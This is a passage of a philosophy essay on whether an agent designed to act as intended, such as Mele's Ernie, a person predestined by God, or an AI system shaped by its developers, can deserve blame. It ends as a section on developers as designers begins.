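Tierney and Glick conclude that the account shows where to intervene. If the pothole has the most stable link to the crash, filling it is, other things being equal, the best way to prevent the crash, but the driver is still to blame. Similarly, someone who wanted to prevent Bernie's fire could try to change his mind. To prevent Ernie's, it would be better to change Diana's mind, since she would have allowed for anyone who might talk him out of it. This difference between the two men's situations would make the no-difference premise false if the premise concerned prevention. But it concerns responsibility, and Deery and Nahmias still have to explain why blame should belong at the best place to prevent an act.

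Torek suggests one explanation, that Diana usurps Ernie's control. Had his deliberations gone differently, she would have used other motives to get the same deed. Yet Frankfurt's Black has this kind of power over Jones, who still seems responsible. Deery and Nahmias reply that Black did nothing and so was not a cause. De Marco and Cyr doubt this, because Black's earlier decision to make sure Jones acts seems strongly linked to what Jones does.

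Even if the reply succeeds, the fact that Diana acted cannot be what excuses Ernie, because the Diana who would not have adjusted her design also acted, and on this account her Ernie is responsible. So neither being ready to secure the deed nor making the agent is enough by itself to excuse him. The account has to say that the two together excuse him, although Diana's readiness adds nothing to what she actually does to Ernie. The account can use her plan to explain why the warehouse burned, but it gives no independent reason to think that Ernie deserves less blame for burning it.

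## Designers who can only make an action likely

If Diana's power over the fire does not excuse Ernie, perhaps determinism does. One way to test this is to keep the designer but remove determinism. Then the past and the laws of nature don't settle whether Ernie burns the warehouse, and Diana can at best make the fire likely. If he still seems blameless, determinism can't be the whole reason, and libertarians, who think that undetermined people can deserve blame, also face a problem.

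A designer may be unsure of the outcome because she lacks information or because the outcome is not yet settled. If Deery and Nahmias are right that determinism does not guarantee prediction, a Diana in a deterministic universe might know only that the fire is 99 per cent likely, even though Ernie's future is already fixed. Testing whether determinism affects Ernie's responsibility therefore requires cases in which nothing settles beforehand what he will do.

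### Three ways to get an arsonist

Suppose Diana knows only the odds of Ernie's choices. Her plan for his life includes 100 choices, and each has a 0.99 probability of going as she intends, provided the earlier ones have. She can be confident about any single choice, but the probability that all 100 go as intended is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so her plan for his whole life will probably fail. To have a 95 per cent chance of the whole plan succeeding, she would need a probability of about 0.9995 for each choice.

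In a deterministic universe, a designer who controls every act also controls the whole life, which is why Mele could stipulate that Diana intends everything Ernie does. Without determinism, she can be nearly sure of each act and still be unlikely to get the whole life she planned. Her control over the fire depends on how many different courses his life could take and still lead to it. Suppose each choice has a 99 per cent chance of going as planned. If Ernie reaches the warehouse only by making all 100 choices as planned, the chance of a fire is 37 per cent. If he would have ended up at the gate with a match whatever he had done before, the chance is 99 per cent.

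A different Diana cannot influence the odds, so she makes many men, puts each in a sealed world of his own, and keeps only those who start the fire. If one man in a hundred would do so, the chance that none of 300 does is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. She therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one arsonist, even though each man was 99 per cent likely to go home. This Diana controls whether there is an arsonist without controlling whether any particular man becomes one. Similarly, someone who offers a bribe to 300 clerks can be almost certain that one will accept, and the clerk who accepts is no less corrupt because the briber asked so many.

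Making many agents is a poor way for a designer to get one whose whole life goes as planned, but it works much better if each choice is already likely to go her way. If a life contains 20 choices and each is an even gamble, only about one man in a million will make all of them as she wishes, and she would need about three million men for a 95 per cent chance of success. If a life contains 100 choices and each has a 0.99 chance of going as she wishes, seven men give her a 96 per cent chance that at least one lives exactly as planned.

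A designer could also make one person repeat a choice until she acts as intended. Clarke, in *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012), imagines Brown, who wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens. Whenever she freely chooses organic eggs, he erases her memory of the choice and makes her choose again. Clarke thinks that when she finally picks the eggs Brown wants, she is not responsible. Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2020), replies that Brown never changed her values or desires, and that she could have taken the organic eggs every time. Cyr also denies Clarke's claim that she is bound to give in eventually. If she has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the caged eggs each time, she has about a 95 per cent chance of choosing them at least once in 29 rounds. Clarke is therefore right about the series as a whole, but Cyr is right about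 each choice in it, and this favours Cyr because people are blamed for particular choices.

Suppose that Diana knows, for every cell she might make, what the person it became would freely do. Theologians who credit God with such knowledge call it middle knowledge. She can then pick a cell that would become a man who burns the warehouse, and she can plan the rest of his life just as reliably, although no earlier cause determines anything he does. Todd thinks that a designer of free people ought to be nervous, but he makes an exception for one with a crystal ball. If her confidence somehow came from the future itself, he would not immediately doubt Ernie's freedom. But a crystal ball that shows what Ernie will do can't help Diana decide whether to make him, whereas middle knowledge tells her what he would do before she decides. If Ernie is not responsible in this case, a designer's complete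 control is enough to excuse people even without determinism. Otherwise, a person can be responsible for what he does even when a designer has guaranteed every act of his life.

### A problem for libertarians?

In 2005, before he published the zygote argument, Mele altered Pereboom's stories so that the manipulated man had a tiny chance of being incapacitated instead of doing what the manipulators wanted. The man's action was no longer determined, but he still seemed unfree, and Mele concluded that determinism was not the best explanation of this. Cova similarly found in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that readers held a designed killer about equally responsible whether the killing had been certain or 95 per cent likely.

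A libertarian can dismiss such a case, since a man whose only alternative is to pass out has no more choice than before. De Marco and Cyr therefore adapt a fuller case of Mele's. Paru is as kind as Sally was, but she dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her overnight as Sally's psychologists changed Sally. The next day, until the last moment, she could choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. Paru had a choice between two actions, which is all the openness many libertarian conditions require. But both actions were murders, and a libertarian could insist that a person is blameworthy only if she had a decent option. Matt King gave a version with one good and one bad option in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2013).

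King used such cases to set a dilemma for libertarians who argue from manipulation. They must explain why the manipulated agent is not responsible, and the explanation has to cover both the determined victim and the undetermined one. If they appeal to something special about manipulation, the no-difference premise fails, as Kearns had also argued. If they say that the victim is not the true source of his action, they need an account of sources that excludes everybody in a deterministic world without excluding everybody else. That account would already be incompatibilist, but the argument was supposed to persuade people who are not incompatibilists.

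Libertarians might rest the premise on intuition without giving a reason. King replies with a parallel argument. It seems just as intuitive that the undetermined victim is not responsible, and if we may extend that verdict to ordinary undetermined people, libertarianism fails too. Cyr (2016), in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, argues that libertarians can leave the premise to intuition because the parallel argument fails. Diana's Ernie and his undesigned double both had every act fixed before birth. People in undetermined worlds share no such feature with Paru, since we know very little about how they came to act if we know only that determinism is false there. We therefore cannot extend the verdict about Paru to all of them.

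King's cases may still damage particular libertarian theories. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, argues that incompatibilists never needed to extend the verdict. If a manipulated agent meets all the leading compatibilist conditions and isn't responsible, those conditions are not enough, whatever is true of ordinary people. Cyr turns the same form of argument on libertarians:

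1. Intuitively, a certain designed but undetermined agent is not responsible.
2. According to a given libertarian theory, he is.
3. So that theory is false.

A suitable agent is hard to find. In 2001 Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers suggested Jenny, a painter whom a neurologist turns into the psychological twin of a computer hacker, and who then robs a bank online. But some libertarians also place historical conditions on responsibility, so they can excuse Jenny as Mele excuses Sally. To meet those conditions, the agent would have to be designed from the start.

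### Cyr's undetermined Ernie

Cyr's Diana lives in an indeterministic world. She builds a zygote that will give Ernie, before he makes any morally significant decision, the beliefs, desires and values she wants him to have. With these, his life can follow her plan, and is more likely to than if he had other values. She also interferes without his noticing. She makes him ill when he is about to go to a party where he would meet the love of his life, because that would make A, the action she has planned for him, unthinkable to him. If he ever departs from the plan, she will destroy him immediately. He never does, and he performs A at thirty.

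Cyr fills in the rest of Ernie's life to meet the conditions of the main libertarian theories. At several points Ernie is torn between what morality requires and what he thinks is good for him. Either choice is open, and his choices shape the character from which he later acts, as Kane requires. Ernie also causes his intentions himself, as required by other libertarians, who think it is not enough for events inside him to cause them. Carl Ginet's theory allows a free decision to have no cause, and Cyr leaves room for that as well. All three theories therefore imply that Ernie is free when he does A.

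Cyr does not find it intuitive that this Ernie lacks responsibility, just as hard-line compatibilists do not find it intuitive that Mele's Ernie does. But he claims that anyone who thinks Mele's Ernie is not responsible should think the same of this one. Manipulation would then be a problem either for everyone who believes in responsibility or for none of them. If it is a problem for all of them, sceptics about responsibility would benefit most.

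One reason to hesitate is that this Diana, unlike Mele's, goes on interfering after she has made the cell, so a reader who excuses Cyr's Ernie may be thinking of the party he missed. If so, the case would show that lifelong meddling excuses people, which libertarians and compatibilists can both accept.

The freer Ernie is, the less Diana has to do with what he does. If he faces ten torn choices and each has an even chance of going her way, her plan succeeds about once in a thousand lives, and when it does succeed it is hard to see him as her instrument. If each goes her way with probability 0.99, the plan succeeds about nine times in ten, but then he may not have been very torn. Cyr states no odds, so readers can imagine whichever they like. In their later survey, De Marco and Cyr grant that it is difficult to describe a case of original design in which the agent meets the usual libertarian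 conditions and yet seems not to be responsible. The only attempt they know of is Cyr's. Without a better one, the undetermined cases leave libertarians and compatibilists in the same position about people like Sally, but perhaps not about Ernie.

### Ernie settles what Diana left open

The obvious libertarian reply is that an undetermined Ernie settles whether to start the fire. Diana made the fire likely, but Ernie started it when he could have gone home instead, given the same past and the same laws of nature.

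Todd (2019), in *The Replication Argument for Incompatibilism*, supports this reply with a story. A traveller lands on a planet and looks into a sealed, transparent world, where a man called Barry is framing an employee for his own fraud. She is furious with him. Then she finds thousands more such worlds, with the same Barry telling the same lies. An inscription by their architect, Jane, explains that she made 10,000 identical deterministic worlds to prove that she can get exactly the story she wants. The traveller still thinks Barry is an awful person, but she can no longer bring herself to condemn him. In the alternative version, Jane starts every world in the same state but cannot say what the people in it will do. If a world happens to follow her script, that is "mere luck". Todd thinks the traveller should keep blaming any Barry who lies in this version, since other Barrys with the same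 start in life told the truth.

Todd does not say how many honest Barrys there have to be. Suppose the chance that Barry lies is 99 per cent. The traveller will then find about 9,900 liars and 100 honest men. Perhaps the hundred are enough to bring back her anger at the liars, but it is hard to see why they would be if one honest man in 10,000 would not.

Cyr raises a different objection. If the relevant difference between the two Ernies is the freedom to do otherwise, then the problem with the original Ernie was that he lacked this freedom, and a compatibilist who already has an answer to that problem needs no new reply to the Diana case. This seems right, but it concerns how much the zygote argument adds to older arguments. It gives a libertarian no reason to think that the undetermined Ernie is blameless.

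### Could the odds matter?

A libertarian who wants to excuse a heavily designed Ernie but still blame ordinary people might say that Ernie is not responsible once the odds that he will act as intended pass a certain level. Neal Tognazzini expects libertarians to say something like this. In a remark that Cyr quotes, he says they will worry about any agent whose actions and values seem to be at someone else's mercy, "even if the manipulator only made the action 99 percent probable".

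It is hard to know what the level would apply to. Suppose it is 95 per cent, and each of Ernie's 100 choices had a 0.99 probability of going as Diana wished. If the level applies to single acts, every choice is above it and he is responsible for none of them. If it applies to his life as a whole, he is free, because the probability that all 100 choices would go as she wished was only about 37 per cent. The probability also depends on how an act is described. It may be 99 per cent likely that Ernie burns the warehouse but only 60 per cent likely that he burns it on a Thursday.

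A further difficulty is that many people are extremely predictable in ordinary life. A cashier who has stolen from every till he ever worked at may be 99 per cent likely to steal from the next. People do not excuse him for that, and if anything they blame him more than a colleague who wavered and gave in once. So a high probability does not excuse by itself. Somebody else would have to have arranged it, which raises again the problem of whether a designer's intentions can change what the designed person deserves. Cyr thinks the probability matters little. If Diana would destroy Ernie for leaving the plan, he seems to be at her mercy even when her chance of success is far below 99 per cent.

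One could avoid a sharp limit by letting blame fall gradually as the odds rise. De Marco and Cyr report that Montminy and Tinney made such a proposal in 2018 about the man in Pereboom's first case. They hold him responsible, but less so than an ordinary murderer, because doing the right thing is harder for him. He refrains in only a few of the nearby possible situations in which he could kill for gain. But a habitual thief also refrains from stealing in only a few such situations, so if rarity alone lowered blame, people could deserve less of it by becoming thoroughly dishonest. The proposal is more plausible if the rarity reflects real difficulty, such as a craving or a terror that the person has to overcome. Mele's Ernie has no such difficulty, and an undetermined Ernie need not have any either.

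That leaves the limit at exactly 100 per cent. The limit is principled, because what counts is whether Ernie could have done anything else, however unlikely. But it means that a man with a one-in-a-million chance of going home may deserve full blame while a man with no chance of it deserves none, even if neither they nor anyone who knows them could ever detect the difference. Libertarians who treat the ability to do otherwise as essential are already committed to something like this. They can add that responsibility requires more than an open alternative, so such a slim chance alone need not make anyone responsible.

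### What Ernie gains from chance

A chance of going home makes Ernie harder to predict, but does not by itself give him more control. In one of Todd's variations, Diana determines that Ernie will lie, then forgets whether she did the calculation correctly. Todd points out that her forgetting cannot make Ernie any freer, because it changes nothing about him.

Real chance does change his situation, but perhaps not in a way that matters to his responsibility. Suppose Diana puts an unstable atom in his brain that has a one per cent chance of decaying just as he raises the match. If it decays, he loses interest in the fire and goes home. She can no longer be certain that he will start the fire, and it is now true that he might not have started it. Yet he has no more say over the atom than over the laws of nature, and it gives him no more control over his act than picking some words at random gives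 a chatbot over its answers. This is the old objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck.

Libertarians answer that it matters where the chance occurs. If Ernie faces one of Kane's torn choices, between saving his business and sparing his competitor, he will act for a reason of his own whichever way he decides. That is much better than having a random event in an atom settle what he does, but it may not be better than the same deliberation without any chance in it. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes this point against Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defend libertarian free will against the luck objection. It credits them with useful arguments but denies they have shown that an open future would make people more responsible than determinism would. Potter and Mitchell themselves hold that small-scale randomness has to be kept in check before a person can control anything.

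The odds of an action don't settle whether the libertarian can meet that challenge. An Ernie with a faulty atom and an Ernie with a bad conscience may each have a one per cent chance of going home. Diana would assign the same probability to both, but only the Ernie with the bad conscience would be going home for a reason.

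## God as the designer: creation, predestination and human responsibility

Mele invented Diana in 2006, but theologians had worried about a being in her position for nearly two thousand years. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally believe that God made human beings, knew what they would do and will judge them for it. Paul raises the difficulty in his letter to the Romans, written in the 50s AD. He discusses the Pharaoh of Exodus, whose heart God hardened so that he refused to let the Israelites leave Egypt, and then imagines an objector. In the translation that Flew uses in *Human Freewill and Divine Predestination*, the objector asks, "Why doth he yet find fault? For who hath resisted his will?" Paul replies that a pot cannot ask the potter why he made it as he did, and that a potter may make one vessel for honour and another for dishonour from the same clay.

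According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, Greek philosophers before Christianity had already seen that divine foreknowledge raises a problem for free will. But Paul's potter also makes the pot, rather than only foreseeing what it will be like.

Paul defends the potter's right to do as he likes with his clay, but that right does not show that a pot deserves blame for its shape. Pharaoh also differs from the pot because he had a heart before God hardened it. He resembles Sally, whose values the psychologists replaced, whereas the pot had no earlier self and resembles Ernie. Theo-Puzzles' *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem* (2022) treats Pharaoh as a possible victim of manipulation and adds that if God determines every human action, whatever is true of Pharaoh seems true of everyone.

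### Grace, acquired acts and first causes

Augustine's problem concerned grace, the help God gives people towards salvation. If people believe or don't believe only because of their own choices, believers can take some credit for their salvation. In works of the 420s, Augustine answered that God predestined some people to salvation, choosing them before the creation and giving them the will to believe. Everyone else, he held, receives the punishment that Adam's sin earned for the whole human race, so God shows mercy to those he saves without being unjust to the rest. Augustine insisted that people whose wills God moves are still free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* notes that some readers think he meant freedom in a compatibilist sense by then.

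In the sixteenth century, John Calvin argued that if God had merely foreseen Adam's sin and allowed it, the event that ruined the human race would have happened outside God's control. Calvin therefore taught that God decreed that sin too, and that he destined some people for eternal life and others for damnation without regard to anything he foresaw in them. To explain how the damned could still be guilty, Calvin distinguished necessity from compulsion, as Martin Luther had done in his dispute with Erasmus. Luther wrote that a man without God's spirit necessarily does evil but does it willingly, unlike a thief dragged off to punishment. The same description fits Ernie, and Schlick made much the same point about determinism in 1930. The distinction shows that nobody forces the sinner, but he still has no say in what he wants.

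Muslim theologians were already debating a similar problem before the tenth century. The Mu'tazilites argued that a just God would punish people only for acts that they themselves create. Al-Ash'ari objected that this would make every human a creator, when only God creates. He proposed that God creates both the act and the person's power to do it, and the person "acquires" the act. A man can feel the difference between shivering with fever and walking across a room. God creates both movements, but the man acquires only the walk, so he can be responsible only for the walk.

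Critics asked what acquiring an act could add if God creates everything about it, and "more obscure than al-Ash'ari's acquisition" became a proverb. The doctrine is still useful because, like compatibilist conditions, it distinguishes the acts that belong to a person from the movements that merely happen to him, without making him the ultimate origin of anything. But a Mu'tazilite would say that this distinction isn't enough to make God's punishment just.

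In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that God causes everything but that creatures are real causes too. When fire burns cotton, God is the primary cause, who gives the fire its power, keeps it in existence and brings about each exercise of the power, while the fire is a secondary cause. The burning comes wholly from God and wholly from the fire, at different levels. Some followers of al-Ash'ari held instead that fire does not really burn cotton, because God creates the burning whenever the two meet. Aquinas applied his account to human choices as well. He thought God can move a person's will from within because he gives it its existence, whereas any other agent that moved the will would do violence to it. Flew points out that Aquinas rejected a milder view on which God gives people only the power to will and leaves its use to them.

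Aquinas did not want to trace sin to God, so he compared it to a limp. The power of walking causes the movement, but the crooked leg causes the fault in it. Similarly, God causes whatever is real in a sinful act, and only the defect comes from the sinner. The difficulty is that God also made the leg. Aquinas could answer that a defect is only the absence of something good, so God does not make it. But a designer can leave something out on purpose. Suppose Ernie's fault is that he doesn't care enough about his competitor. Diana chose his zygote because it would grow into a man with that lack, so saying that she made only what was there would be a poor defence.

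### Why not make people who always choose well?

These theologians were trying to show that God could justly judge the people he had made. In 1955 two philosophers used similar ideas to argue that God does not exist. They were attacking the free will defence, according to which a good and all-powerful God allows wrongdoing because free creatures are worth having even though they sometimes do wrong. On this view, the wrong is their doing and not God's.

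Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. He argued that if someone can freely choose the good once, there is no contradiction in their freely choosing it every time. Flew, writing in the same year, argued that an action can be free even if earlier causes determine it, so God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone always freely did right. Flew's God is in effect a benevolent version of Diana, since if she can create someone who freely commits arson, she can also create someone who freely never does. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, agrees that if compatibilism is true, God could ensure this just by choosing suitable laws and a suitable starting state. He thinks this is why defenders of the free will defence are usually libertarians.

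In *The Free Will Defence*, Plantinga offered to let Flew keep the word "free". He called an action "unfettered" if it is free in Flew's sense and also has no determining cause, and restated the defence by saying that God wanted people whose actions were unfettered. Plantinga thought this showed Flew's objection to be merely verbal. I think it instead moves the dispute from the meaning of "free" to the value of unfettered action, because a compatibilist can now ask why it is better to risk an unfettered arson than to have a fettered act of kindness.

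In reply to Mackie, Plantinga pointed out that "God creates free people such that they always do right" can mean two things. It may mean that God causes them always to do right freely, which is contradictory if freedom excludes being determined. Or it may mean that God creates free people who, as it turns out, always do right, which is possible, but whether it happens is up to them.

Suppose God wants a red-haired man, born in Stuttgart in 1910, who is free to do a certain wrong act and never does it. God can arrange the hair, the birthplace and the freedom. But suppose that this man, if God made him, would do the act. If God leaves him free, he does it, and if God stops him, he is not free. Either way, God does not get the man he wanted. Plantinga then argues that the same might hold for every free person God could make:

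1. God is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.
2. God creates some free people.
3. Every free person God could create would do at least one wrong act.
4. So God creates people who do wrong.

If the first three claims can be true together, God's goodness does not contradict human wrongdoing, so Plantinga does not have to show that claim 3 is true or even likely. This answers the charge of contradiction well, but it would be astonishing if claim 3 were true. If a typical person faced 1,000 moral choices and had a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, about one such person in 23,000 would never go wrong, and God has far more than 23,000 possible people to choose from.

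Gale (1990) observes in *Freedom and the Free Will Defense* that each version of the free will defence explains differently how God could be unable to produce moral good without moral evil. Jason Turner proposed a compatibilist explanation in 2013. On his principle, a person does not act freely if someone knowingly arranges for the act to be determined in order to get him to do it. God therefore could not deliberately produce people who always freely did right, although blind causes might. This principle resembles Waller's about Diana and has a similar drawback. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* notes that people's freedom in a sinless world would depend on why God created it. They would not be free if he chose it because nobody in it sinned, but they might be if he chose it for its mountains.

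### Choosing among free creatures

Plantinga's argument assumes that there is a truth about what the man from Stuttgart would do if God created him. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, had based a theory of providence on such truths in 1588. He wanted people to have libertarian freedom without leaving God to gamble on how they would use it. His theory has four steps, which follow one another in order of explanation and need not take any time:

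1. God knows all necessary truths, and therefore everything that could happen. He knows that Ernie could burn the warehouse and that he could go home. Molina called this natural knowledge.
2. God knows what every possible free creature would do in every situation. He knows that Ernie, with his business failing and the warehouse unguarded, would freely burn it. This is middle knowledge. The truth about Ernie could have been different, but God did not make it true.
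3. God decides which creatures to create and in which situations.
4. From this decision and his middle knowledge, God knows everything that will actually happen. Molina called this free knowledge.

If Ernie would burn the warehouse in a particular set of circumstances, God cannot put him in exactly those circumstances and have him freely go home instead. God can change the circumstances, for example by adding a night watchman, or create somebody else.

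Other accounts of God's knowledge make it less useful to him in deciding what to create. Boethius placed God outside time, where he sees all of history at once, but this helps him no more than a crystal ball would help Diana. Open theists accept that God can rely only on probabilities. Thomas Flint objects that when an outcome depends on many free acts, their probabilities must be multiplied together, as they were for the Diana who knew only the odds. He also imagines a parent who could know for certain that her child would freely grow into a good and happy adult, and says he would choose that certainty over mere hope without hesitation.

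The main objection is that nothing seems to make the truths of middle knowledge true. Robert Adams argued that Ernie's character does not necessitate the fire, since he is free, and that there may never be an actual fire for the truth to match. Plantinga replied that a truth about what someone freely did yesterday needs no basis beyond the fact that he did it, and that the same holds for a truth about what someone would do. The comparison is less convincing for people God never creates, who never do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if such truths exist, God has no way to learn them before deciding whom to create. They do not follow from necessary truths, and he could observe what Ernie does only after deciding to create him.

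If Molina's God has this knowledge, he can plan Ernie's life as reliably as the version of Diana who used it to pick her cell. Mele's Diana determines what Ernie does, but this need not give her more power over him than Molina's God has, because she too works with truths she did not make. The laws of nature settle what each zygote would become, and she can only choose among the zygotes. A God who determines everything differs from both because he also settles what each creature would do.

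| Designer | What settles how Ernie would act in a given situation | Could the designer have had the same Ernie go home in that situation? | Could Ernie go home, given everything that came before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele's Diana | Laws of nature she did not make | No | No |
| Molina's God | Nothing beyond what Ernie would freely choose | No | Yes |
| A God who determines everything | God's own will | Yes | No |

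Anyone who excuses Diana's Ernie because of her plan should excuse Molina's Ernie too. Waller's three conditions apply to Molina's Ernie if God intends the fire. On Deery and Nahmias's account, God would be the causal source of the fire, since he would have accounted for anything that might have prevented it. But someone who excuses Diana's Ernie because he could not have gone home doesn't have that reason to excuse Molina's Ernie, who could have.

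Tom's leaving the safe open for Sam did not seem to make Sam any less to blame for stealing the cash, and this favours holding Molina's Ernie responsible. God's choice covers Ernie's whole life, including the choices that formed his character, but on Molina's view Ernie made those choices freely too. Molina's God therefore plays the same part as Diana, but without determinism, and his Ernie has the freedom that libertarians say Diana's Ernie lacks.

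### A God who determines everything

Theological determinists hold that God determines every event. Furlong and Vicens, in *Theological Determinism*, quote Heath White's definition, on which the facts about God's will both entail and explain every other fact that could have been otherwise. According to Hart (2019), in *Theological Determinism and the Goodness of God*, most theistic philosophers today are libertarians, while theological determinists are usually compatibilists. Furlong and Vicens note that physics may limit which view theists can take. If physicists found that the universe is deterministic, a theist who rejected theological determinism would have to say that something other than God had determined it.

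Such a God seems to have the same relation to everyone that Diana has to Ernie. Gary Watson saw in 1999 that compatibilists would find this hard to avoid. If people in a deterministic world can meet the conditions that compatibilists consider sufficient for responsibility, a sufficiently powerful being could create that world on purpose, and its people would still meet them. Cyr concludes in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists* that anyone who thinks responsibility can survive determination by nature should think it can survive determination by God.

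Cyr defends this by looking at the first thing a person is responsible for. Little Plum wants to snatch his sister's toy but decides not to, because he wants to please their father. He did not choose the character from which he acts, and compatibilists have to accept that he can be responsible anyway. Cyr compares him with an exact duplicate whom neuroscientists programmed at birth. The duplicate has just as much control over leaving the toy alone, and the two boys have equal control over everything they do later. Cyr infers that they are equally responsible all their lives. This is persuasive if responsibility depends only on control and on knowing what one is doing. Waller and Turner think that another agent's purposes matter too, and Cyr answers that they have not explained why.

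Katherin Rogers argues in the opposite direction. She imagines a series of universes in which God makes you choose to commit murder, at first directly and then through more and more intermediate causes. In the last one, God arranges the starting conditions and disappears. Rogers says that if you are not responsible there, you would not be responsible in a deterministic universe that never had a God. Cyr accepts the comparison but starts from the universe without God, where he thinks you can be responsible. As with Fischer's John and Mary, the comparison does not show whether to start from the universe with God or the one without.

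Flew complained that a God who determined people would be manipulating them. Helm (2009) replied that, if so, our genes manipulate us on Flew's own view. Peter Byrne defended Flew by pointing out that God has beliefs and intentions, whereas genes do not. Helm asked why that should matter. The difference clearly matters to whether God deserves blame, since nobody can blame a gene. But Byrne's defence requires that it also change what the human being deserves, and showing that takes an argument like the one Waller tried to give.

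### The author and her characters

Some theologians reject the comparison with Diana because she is one cause among others, acting thirty years before the fire, whereas God made the whole order of causes and is not part of it. Hugh McCann compares God to a novelist, who creates her characters and their deeds together rather than pushing the characters into doing things. In his phrase, "she only makes them doing it". McCann concludes that determination by God leaves people free, although determination by nature would not.

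The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for this view. If God caused Ernie's decision by issuing a command, he would also have to create the causal link between the command and the decision. If he created that link by another command, he would need another link, and so on without end. It is better to say that God creates the decision directly. Then no earlier event acts on Ernie, and God's creating the decision is not something separate that pushes Ernie into it.

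Comparing God to a novelist is less helpful than it looks. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* blame Raskolnikov for killing the pawnbroker, and it would be silly to excuse him because Dostoevsky wrote the scene. But they judge him within the story, where Dostoevsky doesn't exist. Outside the story, nobody thinks Raskolnikov deserves anything, because he isn't real. God's creatures are real people, and in the traditional account their author judges them. If Raskolnikov came to life and Dostoevsky sent him to prison, Raskolnikov could fairly make the same complaint as Paul's objector.

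The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general problem. If the consequence argument works for the past and the laws of nature, it should also work for God's will, because people have no control over that either, wherever or whenever he exists. Removing the gap between God's will and Ernie's decision doesn't solve this problem, since on White's definition God's will still explains the decision and not the other way round.

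God may even be a greater threat to responsibility than nature is. Torek could answer the worry about the distant past by saying that, under deterministic laws, the future determines the past just as the past determines the future. A theological determinist cannot say that our actions determine God's will just as God's will determines our actions.

Kathryn Tanner and others go further than McCann and say that God's activity is so unlike any created cause that people can have full libertarian freedom while God brings about everything they choose. Thomas Tracy sees a dilemma. If God's causing is nothing like ordinary causing, it is unclear what it means for him to determine anything. If it is similar enough to have a clear meaning, the usual arguments against determinism apply to it. W. Matthews Grant tries to avoid the dilemma by proposing that God causes every choice without determining it,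 a version he says is plainly libertarian. Simon Kittle replies that Grant's view makes God the only real cause, as in the theory about fire and cotton, and that it still counts as determinism on a reasonable definition.

God's place outside the causal order answers one worry, because such a God does not have to interrupt or overpower anything in Ernie to bring about the fire. But it does not give Ernie a say in whether there is a fire. And if divine causation is unlike any other kind, people's reactions to Diana, a goddess who assembles a zygote, tell us little about God, whichever side they seem to favour.

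### Intended sins and undeserved blame

A theological determinist can try to reduce God's part in wrongdoing by saying that God determines sins without intending them. White thinks this is possible, but Furlong, who tests divine determinism against Pereboom's four-case argument in *Challenges of Divine Determinism* (2019), thinks it is difficult to maintain. When Diana wanted only the rescue, she had to accept the fire too, because she did not make the laws that connected them. A God who makes the laws needs some other reason why he could not have had the rescue alone. Furlong also raises an odder difficulty. If every evil is part of God's wise plan, believers apparently ought to give thanks for it.

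Leigh Vicens notes that the New Testament seems to treat sin as inevitable for human beings, which suggests some kind of determinism. But she argues that Christians have good reasons to deny that God is the author of sin, and that denying this seems to require giving up theological determinism. She also explores a position between compatibilism and the denial of free will.

Pereboom agrees with the objector that nobody deserves blame if God determines everything, but he says much of religious life can continue. A woman can still see that she has broken her own principles and feel guilty. Forgiving her can mean no longer treating what she did as a reason to stay at odds with her. God's rewards and punishments can improve people's characters even if nobody deserves them. Justin Capes objects that this view cannot make sense of God's forgiveness, and other critics doubt that it leaves room for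 real repentance. The view is also hard to reconcile with everlasting damnation, since a punishment that never ends leaves no later life for the improved person to lead. Todd's *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* takes up the separate question of whether God could be entitled to blame people whose actions he had determined.

### When the designer is human

Some of these ideas apply to any designer. Luther's distinction between necessity and compulsion and Watson's point about compatibilist conditions don't depend on who made the agent. Aquinas's idea that one act can come wholly from two agents has a human counterpart in Blomberg's view that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does.

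Human designers know much less than God. Mackie considered a mechanic who determines what his machine will do by choosing its materials and structure, but who does not fully understand either and may not foresee the result. Unlike Diana or Molina's God, he cannot go through every possible machine and pick the one that will do exactly what he wants. He is closer to the God of the open theists, who has to take risks. If asked Mackie's question of why he did not make a thing that always chooses well, he can say that he did not know how, an answer no all-powerful being could give.

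Theologians also start from the belief that God is good, so they can suppose that he has an adequate reason for allowing a murder even if nobody can think of one. Byrne doubts that this is enough to justify even God, because Paul taught that one should not do evil so that good may come of it, and a God who determines what people do plans the murder for the sake of the good. We can't presume that a human designer who plans a crime has an adequate reason. If he says that he only took a risk to make something free, the people who might get hurt can ask why he was entitled to take it on their behalf.

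Finally, Aquinas's God keeps creatures in existence at every moment, and nothing would act if he stopped. But what a human designer makes can carry on after the designer dies. The human designer is also an earlier cause within the same world, so he is neither its first cause nor the author of its story. His closest theological parallel is therefore the God in the last of Rogers's universes, who sets everything up and then disappears.

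## AI systems as agents designed to act as intended

Companies that build AI systems come closer than any parent could to doing what Diana does. Parents may hope for an honest child, but a company that makes a chatbot writes down how it should behave, trains it to behave that way, tests it, and can keep it off the market if the results are bad. If Ernie deserves no blame because someone designed him to act as he does, the same excuse might apply to such a system, provided it is the kind of thing that could deserve blame.

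Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are long calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine the network's output for each input. Developers start with random weights and feed in examples in small batches. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. A chatbot usually learns to predict text first, and is then trained further in a way that favours the kinds of answers its developers want. When training ends, the developers fix the weights and run copies of the network for their customers. They don't choose the weights individually, and nobody knows what most of them do.

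### A developer in Diana's place

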